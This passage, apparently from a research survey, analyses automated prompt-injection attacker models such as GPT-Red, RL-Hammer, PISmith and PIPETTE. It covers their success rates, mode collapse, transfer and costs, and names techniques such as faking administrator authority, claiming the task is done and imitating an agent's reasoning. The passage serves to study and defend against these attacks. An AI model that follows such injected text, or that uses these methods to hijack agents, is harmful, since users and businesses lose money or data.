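GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against defenders up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run. At this scale, it is hard to tell how much of GPT-Red's strength comes from self-play and how much from a very capable starting model and extensive training. The test comparisons with GPT-5.5 help show how much the starting model contributed, since GPT-Red began with the same weights.

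### Tests against people, other models and a working business

The largest test used scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, run in an internal replica with GPT-5.1 as the target. For each scenario, the researchers replaced a human competitor's text with text written by a model. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

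Some of this gap comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write a single injection without testing it, and much better when it had the testing tool, with no further training. GPT-Red did better still. It tended to run more tests than GPT-5.5, but it also did better when both had run the same number, so training improved how it used each test. The comparison with people therefore reflects both the attacker's skill and its chance to test injections beforehand. The comparison with GPT-5.5 under equal conditions is better evidence of what training added.

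The 84% is a share of scenarios, and GPT-Red could test many texts before submitting one, so the figure doesn't measure how likely an untested injection is to work. The target also matters. In a similar exercise, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues say this later exercise overstates the danger from real attackers because it leaves out the safeguards around the model in a finished product. The test with GPT-5.1 presumably overstates it for the same reason.

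They add that the result does not make GPT-Red better than people at everything, because people may find situations or types of attack that it misses. In the exercises, somebody else chooses the goal and where the text goes, and GPT-Red searches for wording that will work there. A person might notice that an agent trusts a type of file that the exercises leave out. MUZZLE also searches for places to put the text, but only among the pages its target visits on a given task.

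A second test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 as attackers on ten data-theft tasks that neither had trained on. The target was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker worked on all ten tasks in one long session, where it could choose which to try next and apply what it learned from one to another. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times and tracked its successes as it generated more text. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept solving harder ones.

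Both attackers could learn within the session, so the difference on the hard tasks must come from their weights. Training had made GPT-Red better at making progress after its first ideas failed. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because the comparison covered only ten tasks, three runs and one fairly small target model.

The last test was against a working system, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a close simulation of it, in which GPT-Red could send messages and see which tools the agent used. GPT-Red's goals were to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. After testing in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved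 all three goals on the real machine with a message that used false data to appear to come from an administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced GPT-Red.

This is the only one of the three tests in which the attacker rehearsed on one system and then attacked another. It shows that rehearsing on an approximate copy can be enough, but it is a single case, and a good simulation was available. The attacker also sent its message as a customer, so it did not have to plant it where the agent might come across it. The target did not operate a browser in any of the three tests. Wallace and colleagues describe the competition scenarios as function-calling tasks, and the other two tests involved a coding agent and a shop assistant on Slack.

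OpenAI has since used the same approach to look for other goals. In simulations, it found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026).

### What an outsider could rehearse with

The systems differ greatly in what they receive after each trial:

| System | Attacker's weights | Result of a trial |
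|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | Fixed | Whether the attack worked |
| MUZZLE | Fixed | The language model's inputs and outputs, and a judge's diagnosis |
| Atlas attacker | Trained | The agent's full reasoning and actions |
| GPT-Red | Trained | Sometimes the full run, often with token probabilities, and comments from judge models |

AgentVigil needs only what an outsider with an account can learn by running the agent and checking the outcome. MUZZLE requires a copy of the agent on the attacker's machine, so that the attacker can read the traffic between the agent and the model's provider. That is practical for open-source agents such as BrowserUse, but harder when a company runs the browser on its own computers, because the traffic doesn't pass through the attacker's machine.

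OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning that its Atlas attacker reads, and describes this as a deliberate advantage over outside attackers. Outsiders also seldom get token probabilities for a commercial agent's actions. They usually cannot stop the agent when it reads a page, swap the text and continue from there. They may have to repeat the whole task for every test, on an account that the company can monitor and close.

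These advantages let OpenAI find more attacks for the same effort, but outsiders can sometimes find the same ones. A group outside OpenAI independently discovered the attack that imitates an agent's private reasoning at about the same time as GPT-Red did. In the vending-machine test, seeing the simulated agent's tool calls was enough, and anyone could get that feedback from a copy they built themselves.

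## Why attacker models repeat themselves

An attacker model earns the same reward for reusing a technique that works as for finding another one. Training therefore tends to leave the model with a single technique applied to every task. Machine-learning researchers call this mode collapse. It matters most to developers who retrain their agents on the attacks an attacker model finds, because thousands of versions of one technique may teach an agent to resist only that technique.

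### How one technique takes over

Dymetman (2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*) points out that infinitely many policies earn the maximum when the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If techniques A and B always work, an attacker gets the same reward for using only A, only B or any mixture of the two.

The mixture that training reaches depends on where it starts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for how the ratio between two outcomes changes:

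$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of using each technique, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are their advantages (reward minus the average reward). If both techniques always work, their advantages are equal, so training further favors whichever one the attacker already uses more often.

Suppose an attacker starts by using A in 6% of attempts and B in 4%, and the other 90% of its attempts fail. Applying the rule to all three outcomes gives these stages:

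| Failures | Technique A | Technique B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 2 |
| 26% | 55.5% | 18.5% | 3 |
| 4.9% | 81.5% | 13.6% | 6 |
| 1.2% | 90.5% | 8.2% | 11 |

B grows at first, while there are still many failures to replace. Once failures become rare, A grows and B shrinks, even though B works every time.

The rule describes average updates, but chance can speed up the collapse because an attacker trained with GRPO learns only from the texts it samples. At the start of the example, about 72% of groups of eight contain no use of B. If such a group contains a success with A, the update makes A more likely and tends to make everything else, including B, less likely.

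A penalty for moving away from the starting model would reduce this repetition. Dymetman shows that as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the best policy becomes the starting model restricted to its successful attacks, which in the example means 60% A and 40% B. RL-Hammer and PISmith dropped the penalty, so they lack this protection.

Imitation learning avoids the feedback loop. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning scales each example's update by the probability the model currently assigns to it, whereas imitating fixed examples does not. AdvAgent's first stage should therefore be less prone to collapse, although GPT-4 wrote all of its examples, which may themselves be repetitive.

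### New wording, old technique

Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer often settled on one pattern for all of the attacker's goals. The pattern varied between runs with different random seeds. For example, one run put polite sentences around the request, while another used a commanding tone. The polite version left the request unchanged, so an attacker could discard the trained model and reuse the surrounding sentences.

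Wen and colleagues tried to reduce this repetition by adding a reward for attacks that differed from one another. When the reward measured shared word sequences, the similarity score fell from 0.56 to 0.02. When it compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.36. The success rate stayed at 99% or higher both times. But when they read the attacks, they found that the attackers still used the same technique. The attacker trained with the first reward had varied its capital letters and phrasing, and the one trained with the second had put an unrelated question in front of the same request.

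Entropy bonuses like PISmith's have a similar weakness. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate variety of strategy from variety of wording in mathematical reasoning. For valid, successful answers,

$$H(Y) = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\big[H(Y \mid Z)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the full text and $Z$ the strategy it uses. Applied to attacks, one technique with 100 equally likely wordings has an entropy of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Two techniques with ten wordings each have only $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. An entropy bonus would favour the attacker with one technique.

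Yu and colleagues use $\exp(H(Z))$ as the effective number of strategies among the successes. In the example of A and B, this number falls from 1.96 to 1.33 while the success rate rises from 10% to nearly 99%.

Repetition can also come from the attacker's instructions. Although AutoInject starts afresh on each task, Chen and colleagues found that it repeatedly produced nonsense strings built from the same few unrelated words. One such string worked on 70 of 949 task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 with GPT-4o mini and 2 with GPT-5 nano. The researchers suggest the strings may come from examples in the attacker's prompt, which Claude had written.

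It is unclear how much the string contributed, because Chen and colleagues name two different hand-written injections as the text that came before it. Without the string, one injection works on about 5 of the 949 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other works on about 224.

### A larger collection and a weaker agent

In *PIPETTE*, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH tested whether an attacker that succeeds on more tasks also produces better training data. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against two small open models on 560 tasks from AgentDyn and kept every injection that worked at any point in training.

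They then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the agent to act on an attacked task as it had on the clean version. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

The test used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three attacks not used in training. One was a fixed set of injections that imitate a chat's format. The other two were search programs that could try about 250 injections per task. The last two columns give the highest of the three attack success rates.

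| Target model | Attacker | Tasks broken in training | Working attacks | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

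PISmith's collection was larger for both models, yet it produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups. The only large gap is between 47.5% and 27.5%, which is 19 versus 11 tasks, since each task counts for 2.5 points. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. If the 19 and 11 are treated as results from independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −1 to 41 points.

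The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable. Searching all 420 of the AgentDojo task pairs used elsewhere in the study would have taken up to 209,160 runs per agent, so the researchers chose ten from each of AgentDojo's four areas. Fixed attacks had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B on all 40, and the researchers preferred tasks on which the agent had also completed the user's request. The rates would probably be lower on a random selection.

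Part of the largest gap may reflect differences in the agents' general ability after training. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Qwen agent completed 54.6% of tasks with no attack present, compared with 60.8% after training on PISmith's attacks and 61.9% before any training. An agent that completes fewer of the user's tasks may also complete fewer of the attacker's. The experiment is good evidence that more successes don't guarantee better training data, but weak evidence that they make it worse.

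### Rewarding new techniques

The researchers suspected that PISmith had applied the same few techniques to more tasks. To check, they had to sort attacks by technique. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, sorts them by the mechanism that redirects the model, whatever the wording. *AutoPI* measures an attacker's coverage against a fixed catalogue of techniques. PIPETTE builds its catalogue from the attacks found so far:

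1. A language model reads each working injection and explains in general terms how the text redirects the agent. An injection that combines techniques gets several explanations.
2. An embedding model turns the explanations, not the injections, into lists of numbers. A program then finds 32 components from which it can approximately rebuild every explanation, using only a few components for each.
3. For a new injection, the program finds the components that best rebuild its explanation. Another language model rates how completely they account for the attack, on a scale that the program converts to 0 to 1.

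One technique in the catalogue is to claim that the user's task is already finished. Another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own to-do list. The explanations leave out names, addresses and sums of money, so changing these should not make an old attack look new.

The attacker earns an additional reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - E),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and $E$ is the rating from step 3. A failed attack earns nothing, however unusual it is. The program rebuilds the catalogue every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so each new technique soon stops earning the bonus.

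Suppose six attacks in a group all succeed, five with a familiar technique ($E = 1$) and one with a fairly new one ($E = 0.25$). Plain GRPO would learn nothing from this group, because all six attacks have the same reward. PIPETTE computes a separate advantage for the bonus and gives it a weight of 0.5. Before a final rescaling, the new attack gets an advantage of about +1.12 and the others get about −0.22 each, so the attacker still learns to use the new technique more.

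The researchers then measured how well each attacker's catalogue accounted for the chat-format attacks in the test. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after about 50 steps. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. The comparison favours PIPETTE because its attacker trained on the same kind of score. The researchers also had not checked the rating model against human labels.

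Retraining on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest hijack rate in all four set-ups. With reinforcement learning, the rates were 20.0% for Qwen3-4B and 10.0% for Llama, and with fine-tuning they were 2.5% and 5.0%. But PIPETTE's attacker also succeeded on the most tasks and supplied the most working attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, so the gain may not come from variety alone. It also trained on 12 tasks per step, while the other two attackers trained on four, and it trained on each task about five times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others.

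### How well the retrained agents resist

PIPETTE's full method also changes how the agent is retrained. The agent first learns to check, in its reasoning, whether the content it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Reinforcement learning then rewards individual tokens, because a single reward for the whole run cannot distinguish an agent that obeyed the injection from one that gave up on the task, since both score 0. For each token the agent writes, the program compares the token's probability when the model has been told to ignore the injection with its probability when the model has been told to obey it. The program reinforces tokens that are more likely when the model has been told to ignore the injection.

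The researchers tested three larger or more established models with the two search programs on the same 40 tasks. They also counted how many of 97 tasks each agent completed when not under attack. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are defences from other groups that also retrain the model.

| Agent | Hijacked, tree search | Hijacked, genetic search | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
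| with Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| with PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| with SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| with PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| with PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

The effect on clean tasks was a change of only one task in 97 for each of these models. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 87.5% to 90% of the user's tasks, down from 97.5%.

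On Qwen3-4B, the collection and the simplest form of reinforcement learning cut the success rate of chat-format attacks from 46.2% to 3.6%. The reasoning checks and token rewards lowered it to 1.4%. They helped more with the user's tasks, raising completion under attack from 45.5% to 58.1%.

The search programs were adaptive but fairly weak. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The test tasks were new, but AgentDojo's tasks share some tools with the training tasks and have similar attacker goals, and neither benchmark has the agent operate a browser.

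The researchers also did not train a new attacker model against the retrained agents. They suggest that such an attacker might succeed too rarely to learn. *Climbing the Hill* overcame this problem on other models by using a series of increasingly resistant targets, so a trained attacker might do considerably better than these searches.

### Training against several defenders

Early versions of OpenAI's attacker repeated themselves when they faced a single defender, which is why GPT-Red trained against a varied group.

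The example of A and B shows why this can work. Suppose half the defenders resist A and the other half resist B. An attacker that always uses A succeeds half the time, while one that tests both techniques before choosing can always succeed. Keeping both techniques now earns more reward, but only if the attacker tests first. RL-Hammer also trains against two models, but it sends both the same text and earns the most reward when that text works on both, which favours a universal technique.

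GPT-Red provides less detailed evidence than PIPETTE and gives no figures for its runs with a single defender. In Wallace and colleagues' test with nine defenders, the attacker adapted to its target, but an attacker with one favourite technique per defender would give the same result. They also report that attackers were more likely to collapse when only the attacker was learning. A defender that learns has much the same effect as PIPETTE's growing catalogue, because the attacker stops earning rewards for a technique once the defender resists it.

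### What the number of working attacks measures

PISmith's 7,132 working attacks on Qwen3-4B came from about 385 tasks, or nearly 19 per task. The number of broken tasks is useful to a developer because it is the minimum number of those tasks that an attacker can break. The number of working attacks adds little if most of them repeat a technique, and neither number shows how many separate weaknesses the agent has.

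Repetition does an attacker little harm until somebody blocks the technique. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that spreading probability evenly over all working answers preserves the most success in the worst case when a change disables some of them. At the last stage of the example, the attacker uses A in 90.5% of attempts and B in 8.2%. If a developer blocked A, the attacker's success rate would fall from nearly 99% to about 8% until it learned to use B more often. The developer might think the problem was nearly fixed, although B would still work every time.

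## What carries over to new goals, pages and agents

An attacker may want to reuse a working injection after something has changed. In the share example, the attacker might now want the agent to buy shares in company C instead of company B. The layout of the trading site's page might change. The next user might ask about a drug's side effects instead of a share, or might use an agent that runs on a different language model. Researchers call it transfer when an injection still works after any of these changes.

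How well an attack transfers also depends on whether the attacker reuses a finished text with small edits or a model that can read the new page and write a new text for it. AdvAgent's 97.5% already measures such a model's transfer to new tasks, because the model had not seen the 200 test tasks, though they came from the same four domains as its training tasks.

### Changing one thing at a time

Xu and colleagues took injections that had succeeded against SeeAct running on GPT-4V and reran them with one condition changed. The table shows the percentage that still worked.

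| What changed | Finance | Medical | Housing | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | 100.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Field of the page's code that holds the text | 98.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Position of the text | 26.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 71.0 |
| Model behind the agent (now Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

An attacker can easily change the goal of AdvAgent's injection by having a program fill the placeholder with another name. This requires no new runs of the target agent, so each further goal takes almost no extra work. But the new goals changed only the argument, keeping the same operation on the same page element. The 98.5% result is therefore no evidence that an attacker could turn an injection that changes a share purchase into one that sends out private data.

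Moving the injected text to another undisplayed field made little difference, but moving it from after the targeted element to before it greatly reduced the attack's success on finance sites. Xu and colleagues conclude that position may need tuning for each task, but they don't explain why the drop was largest for finance. In tests on Gemini, finance was also the only domain where prompt-based defences made much difference, so the finance injections may have been succeeding by a narrower margin than the others.

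All of these figures count only injections that worked in the original test, so they are higher than the success rate of a fresh injection would be. If 97.5% of injections work at first and 71.0% of those still work after a change of position, about 69% work both times. The correction is small here because nearly all injections worked at first. If only 20% of injections misled an agent, a 98.5% transfer rate would mean that 19.7% worked for both the old goal and the new one.

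Chance, by contrast, lowers the figures. Suppose an attacker has 200 injections, of which half always work and half work 50% of the time. About 150 succeed on the first run. If the attacker runs those 150 again with nothing changed, only about 125 succeed, or 83%. Xu and colleagues report no such repeat, so the drop from 100% to 97.0% after the change of field could be entirely due to chance. The drop to 18.0% on Gemini is far too large to be explained by chance alone.

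The Gemini test used 25 successful injections from each domain, and 15 of the 18 that transferred were for medical sites. When Xu and colleagues attacked Gemini directly, using its own responses as feedback, their success rate was 99.8%. The training procedure therefore carried over to Gemini much better than the finished injections did. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the attacker model trained on GPT-4V's responses could write new injections that work on Gemini.

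### A reused text against a reused attacker model

Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of reuse on AgentDojo's tool-calling agents. They tested finished texts from AutoInject, each a short addition to a hand-written injection that was developed on one banking task against GPT-5 nano and reused unchanged on other tasks. They also tested RL-Hammer's attacker model, which was trained on 114 banking tasks against GPT-5 nano and wrote a new injection for each test task.

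One test paired a single attacker goal with each of the 16 banking user tasks. The other used eight pairs of user task and attacker goal, two from each of AgentDojo's four areas. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Target model | One goal: AutoInject | One goal: RL-Hammer | Eight combinations: AutoInject | Eight combinations: RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 22.9 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
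| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.9 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | not reported | not reported | 10.0 | 25.0 |

The samples are small. For each of the eight combinations, AutoInject's average covers 15 runs (five source tasks with three random seeds each) and RL-Hammer's covers three, so RL-Hammer's 4.2% is one success in 24 trials. Chen and colleagues write that AutoInject did significantly better on four of the five targets in that test, but their table marks only three of those differences as significant. In the test with one goal, only the difference on GPT-4o mini was significant.

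AutoInject also had an advantage because Chen and colleagues chose its five source tasks from those where the attack had worked best. The hand-written injection in front of each text may account for some of the transfer too, since such injections sometimes work on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash by themselves. Chen and colleagues give no results for the hand-written injection alone on the eight combinations.

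RL-Hammer's attacker model came out ahead only on GPT-5 nano, the model it had trained against. There it succeeded on the two banking combinations, which resembled its training tasks, and failed on the other six. Writing a new text for each task evidently didn't help much when the tasks came from an unfamiliar area.

Surprisingly, AutoInject did far better against Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight varied combinations than on 16 tasks from the area where its texts originated. This is probably because all 16 tasks had the same goal. If a target resists that goal, the test will show almost no transfer, however good the text is.

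Reusing the texts in new areas also disrupted the user's task. On the eight combinations, GPT-4o mini completed 75.0% of user tasks with no attack and 37.5% under AutoInject's texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.0% to 6.7%. Completion can drop even when the attack fails, since RL-Hammer cut Gemini 2.5 Flash to 16.7% without hijacking it once. A user whose agent fails is more likely to look into what happened, so the reused texts would be easier to notice than ones fitted to the task. In the test with one goal, completion stayed near normal except on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it fell from 50.0% to about 34%.

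RL-Hammer's narrow training probably contributed to its narrow success. In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues trained an attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering collection, and it averaged 87% across 13 sets of tasks. With 300 examples from three collections, the average rose to 99%. This transfer was easier, however, because the target model stayed the same and had no tools to operate.

An attacker can also reuse written advice. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system that collects attack strategies in a library. For each new case, a program picks the three most relevant strategies and adds them to the attacker's instructions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the attacker in Chao and colleagues' trial-and-error method, adding the library raised the success rate against GPT-4o mini from 14% to 52%. The attacking model's weights never changed, so at least some of what makes an attacker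 effective can move between models as plain text. However, the attacker could still revise its injections after each failure. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that earlier work on reuse had not concentrated on a harder case, in which the attacker gets a single try and needs the agent to use a tool that never appeared in training.

### An attacker that talks to its target

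In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot to make an agent that manages someone's data take actions it would normally refuse. Slingshot exchanges messages with the agent, as an outside party arranging a meeting might, without planting any text for it to find. The agent has to read and answer such messages to do its job, but it can treat text on a web page as mere data, so the results may not hold for web pages.

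Slingshot is a 7-billion-parameter model trained against Qwen2.5-32B. Nellessen and Kachman tested it on 41 new tasks with 100 attempts each, and compared it with the same model without that training. The table gives average success rates in per cent for some of their targets.

| Target model | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, instructed to attack | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 67.0 |
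| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | 28.3 | 56.0 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0 | 8.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The trained attacker succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the untrained model, simply told what to ask for, succeeded 40.7% of the time, so training added only about 15 points. Nellessen and Kachman had selected the 41 tasks because the untrained attacker almost always failed on them against Qwen2.5-32B. It succeeded on many of the same tasks against Gemini, so they were a hard test only against Qwen, the model used to select them.

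Training made the attacker slightly worse against GPT-5 nano, which refused 99.0% of the time with the trained attacker and 61.6% with the untrained attacker given adversarial instructions. Slingshot had learned to write short, commanding messages, a style that got Qwen to comply but apparently made the request easier for GPT-5 nano to recognise.

Meta-SecAlign-8B is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training against prompt injection, yet Slingshot succeeded more than three times as often against it as against the original. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against one kind of attack can weaken a model's resistance to others. However, Meta-SecAlign is designed to receive untrusted content in a separate part of the input, and they tested it with an ordinary chat format. The untrained attacker also did much better against Meta-SecAlign than against Llama, so the weakness was not specific to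 Slingshot's style.

### From resistant models to weaker ones

The public competition provides the largest test of finished texts. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 human-written attacks that had succeeded on one of the 13 models, and ran each once on all 13 and two others. They left four models out of the scenarios that needed images, because those models couldn't process images or lacked image support in the test. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

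The biggest factor in transfer was whether an attack moved from a robust model to a weaker one or the reverse. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack has to exploit a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for a weak model but fail elsewhere.

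Part of this pattern may also come from differences between the scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, probably ones where any model could easily be led to take the harmful action. The attacks on Qwen came from a wider range, including scenarios in which Opus never failed. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would separate how strong the text is from how easy the goal is. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the transfer rates.

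Wallace and colleagues saw transfer in the same direction within one company's models. When they took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on other GPT versions, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. But attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had tailored to one of nine defenders often failed on the other eight.

An attacker model trained on resistant targets seems to transfer well too. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues tested an attacker trained against targets up to GPT-5.6 Terra on models it had not been trained against, with no further training. It often succeeded against GPT-6 Luna. Against Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence, it succeeded in 49.0% of cases with one attempt and 87.1% within ten. Where transfer is poor but not zero, the same attacker can be the starting point for further training.

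### Why some weaknesses are shared

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), however, reports that injections optimised on open models, using access to their internals, did not transfer to the leading closed models. Injections did carry over to new tasks, and one optimised across many tasks worked at least as well as those optimised for a single task.

This conflicts with the results from *Climbing the Hill* less than it seems to. A method that adjusts individual tokens using a model's internals can exploit quirks from that model's training that other models don't share. An attacker model that writes ordinary sentences is more likely to find a false claim or appearance of authority that any instruction-following model might accept. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* likewise concludes that the meaning and structure of an injection matter more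 than its exact tokens.

Readable text can still be specific to one model, as AdvAgent's 18.0% shows. AdvAgent's second training stage rewards differences as small as one pronoun, and GPT-4V and Gemini need not prefer the same pronoun. If they don't, that stage may have raised success on the training target without making the texts more general. Comparing stage-one and stage-two injections on Gemini would test this.

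Models may also share weaknesses because their developers used similar data and methods. Nellessen and Kachman favour this explanation and speak of a model's "safety genealogy". Their results give it limited support, since Slingshot did worse on the 14B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 than on DeepSeek and Gemini, which come from other companies. The competition offers better evidence that models from different companies share weaknesses. A group of 63 nearly identical texts, all of which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Imitating the model's own reasoning was among the most effective approaches for the GPT, Claude and open-weight models alike. It fell behind three other approaches when Dziemian and colleagues moved finished attacks between models, possibly because each model writes its reasoning in a different format, so that exploiting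 the same weakness takes different wording.

Transfer also depends on the type of agent. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful approaches for each of three types of agent, those that call tools, those that write code and those that operate a screen, and only one approach appeared on more than one list. Most of the transfer results above come from tool-calling agents, so they are weak evidence about a browser agent, which may see the same text as part of a crowded screenshot.

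Partial transfer also makes it harder to compare the safety of different models. The company Gray Swan tests models with an attacker called Shade, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results from 85 recorded agent runs into which Shade inserted injections. The report advises caution in comparing models on this test, partly because Shade trained against Claude models. An attacker that has learned Claude's weaknesses will probably find fewer weaknesses in another company's model, which will then look safer than it is.

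## What an attack costs once the attacker model is trained

Whether training an attacker model pays off depends mainly on how many attacks follow and how badly an untrained attacker would have done.

### A simple cost account

Collecting attempts and training on them is a fixed cost, $F$. Each case (one page, one user's task and one attacker's goal) then has costs of its own. The attacker has to write the text, get it onto the page and keep trying until an attempt works. If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of tries is $1/p$. The expected cost of succeeding in $n$ cases is then

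$$C(n) = F + n\left(g + \frac{c}{p}\right),$$

where $c$ is the cost of one try, including writing the text, and $g$ is the cost of placing text on the page.

Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds in 2% of tries and a trained one in 40%. To succeed once in each case, the untrained attacker needs 50 tries on average and the trained one needs 2.5. If training takes 2,400 runs of the target agent, and each run uses the same resources as a later try, the trained attacker uses fewer runs in total once there are at least 51 cases. For ten cases, it uses 2,425 runs, including training, and the untrained one uses 500. For 500 cases, the totals are 3,650 and 25,000.

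The break-even point depends heavily on the untrained attacker. This table keeps the trained attacker at 40% and the training at 2,400 runs:

| Untrained success rate | Tries per success | Tries saved per case | Cases needed to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 97.5 | 25 |
| 2% | 50 | 47.5 | 51 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.5 | 320 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.5 | 960 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2,880 |

AdvAgent's results fall towards the bottom of such a table. In the final version of their paper, Xu and colleagues also tested injections that GPT-4 wrote without any training, using a method adapted from InjecAgent. These succeeded 64.3% of the time when SeeAct ran on GPT-4V and 28.0% when it ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Based on the success rates for each type of website, the untrained method would need about 1.7 tries per success on GPT-4V and 5.9 on Gemini, while AdvAgent needs barely more than one on either. AdvAgent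 would therefore need roughly 3,800 cases on GPT-4V, or 490 on Gemini, to save as many tries as its 2,400 training runs. AdvAgent was a much better attacker, but these agents were so easy to mislead that it saved few tries per case.

The actual number of tries needed can also differ widely from the expected number. An attacker with a 2% success rate has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. It needs 114 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with five tries at a 40% success rate.

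### When the assumptions fail

Some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so repeated tries on the same one are not independent. *AutoPI* tested the attacker model from *Climbing the Hill* on AgentDojo with an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the target. It broke 42.6% of scenarios on the first try and 87.4% within 100 tries. If tries were independent, the first-try rate would have led to 99.6% within ten. That rate also implies an average of 2.3 tries per success, which is far too low for the remaining eighth of the scenarios, some of which the target may have been unable to carry out. An attacker who can choose among victims would do better to give up early on a difficult one and move to the next.

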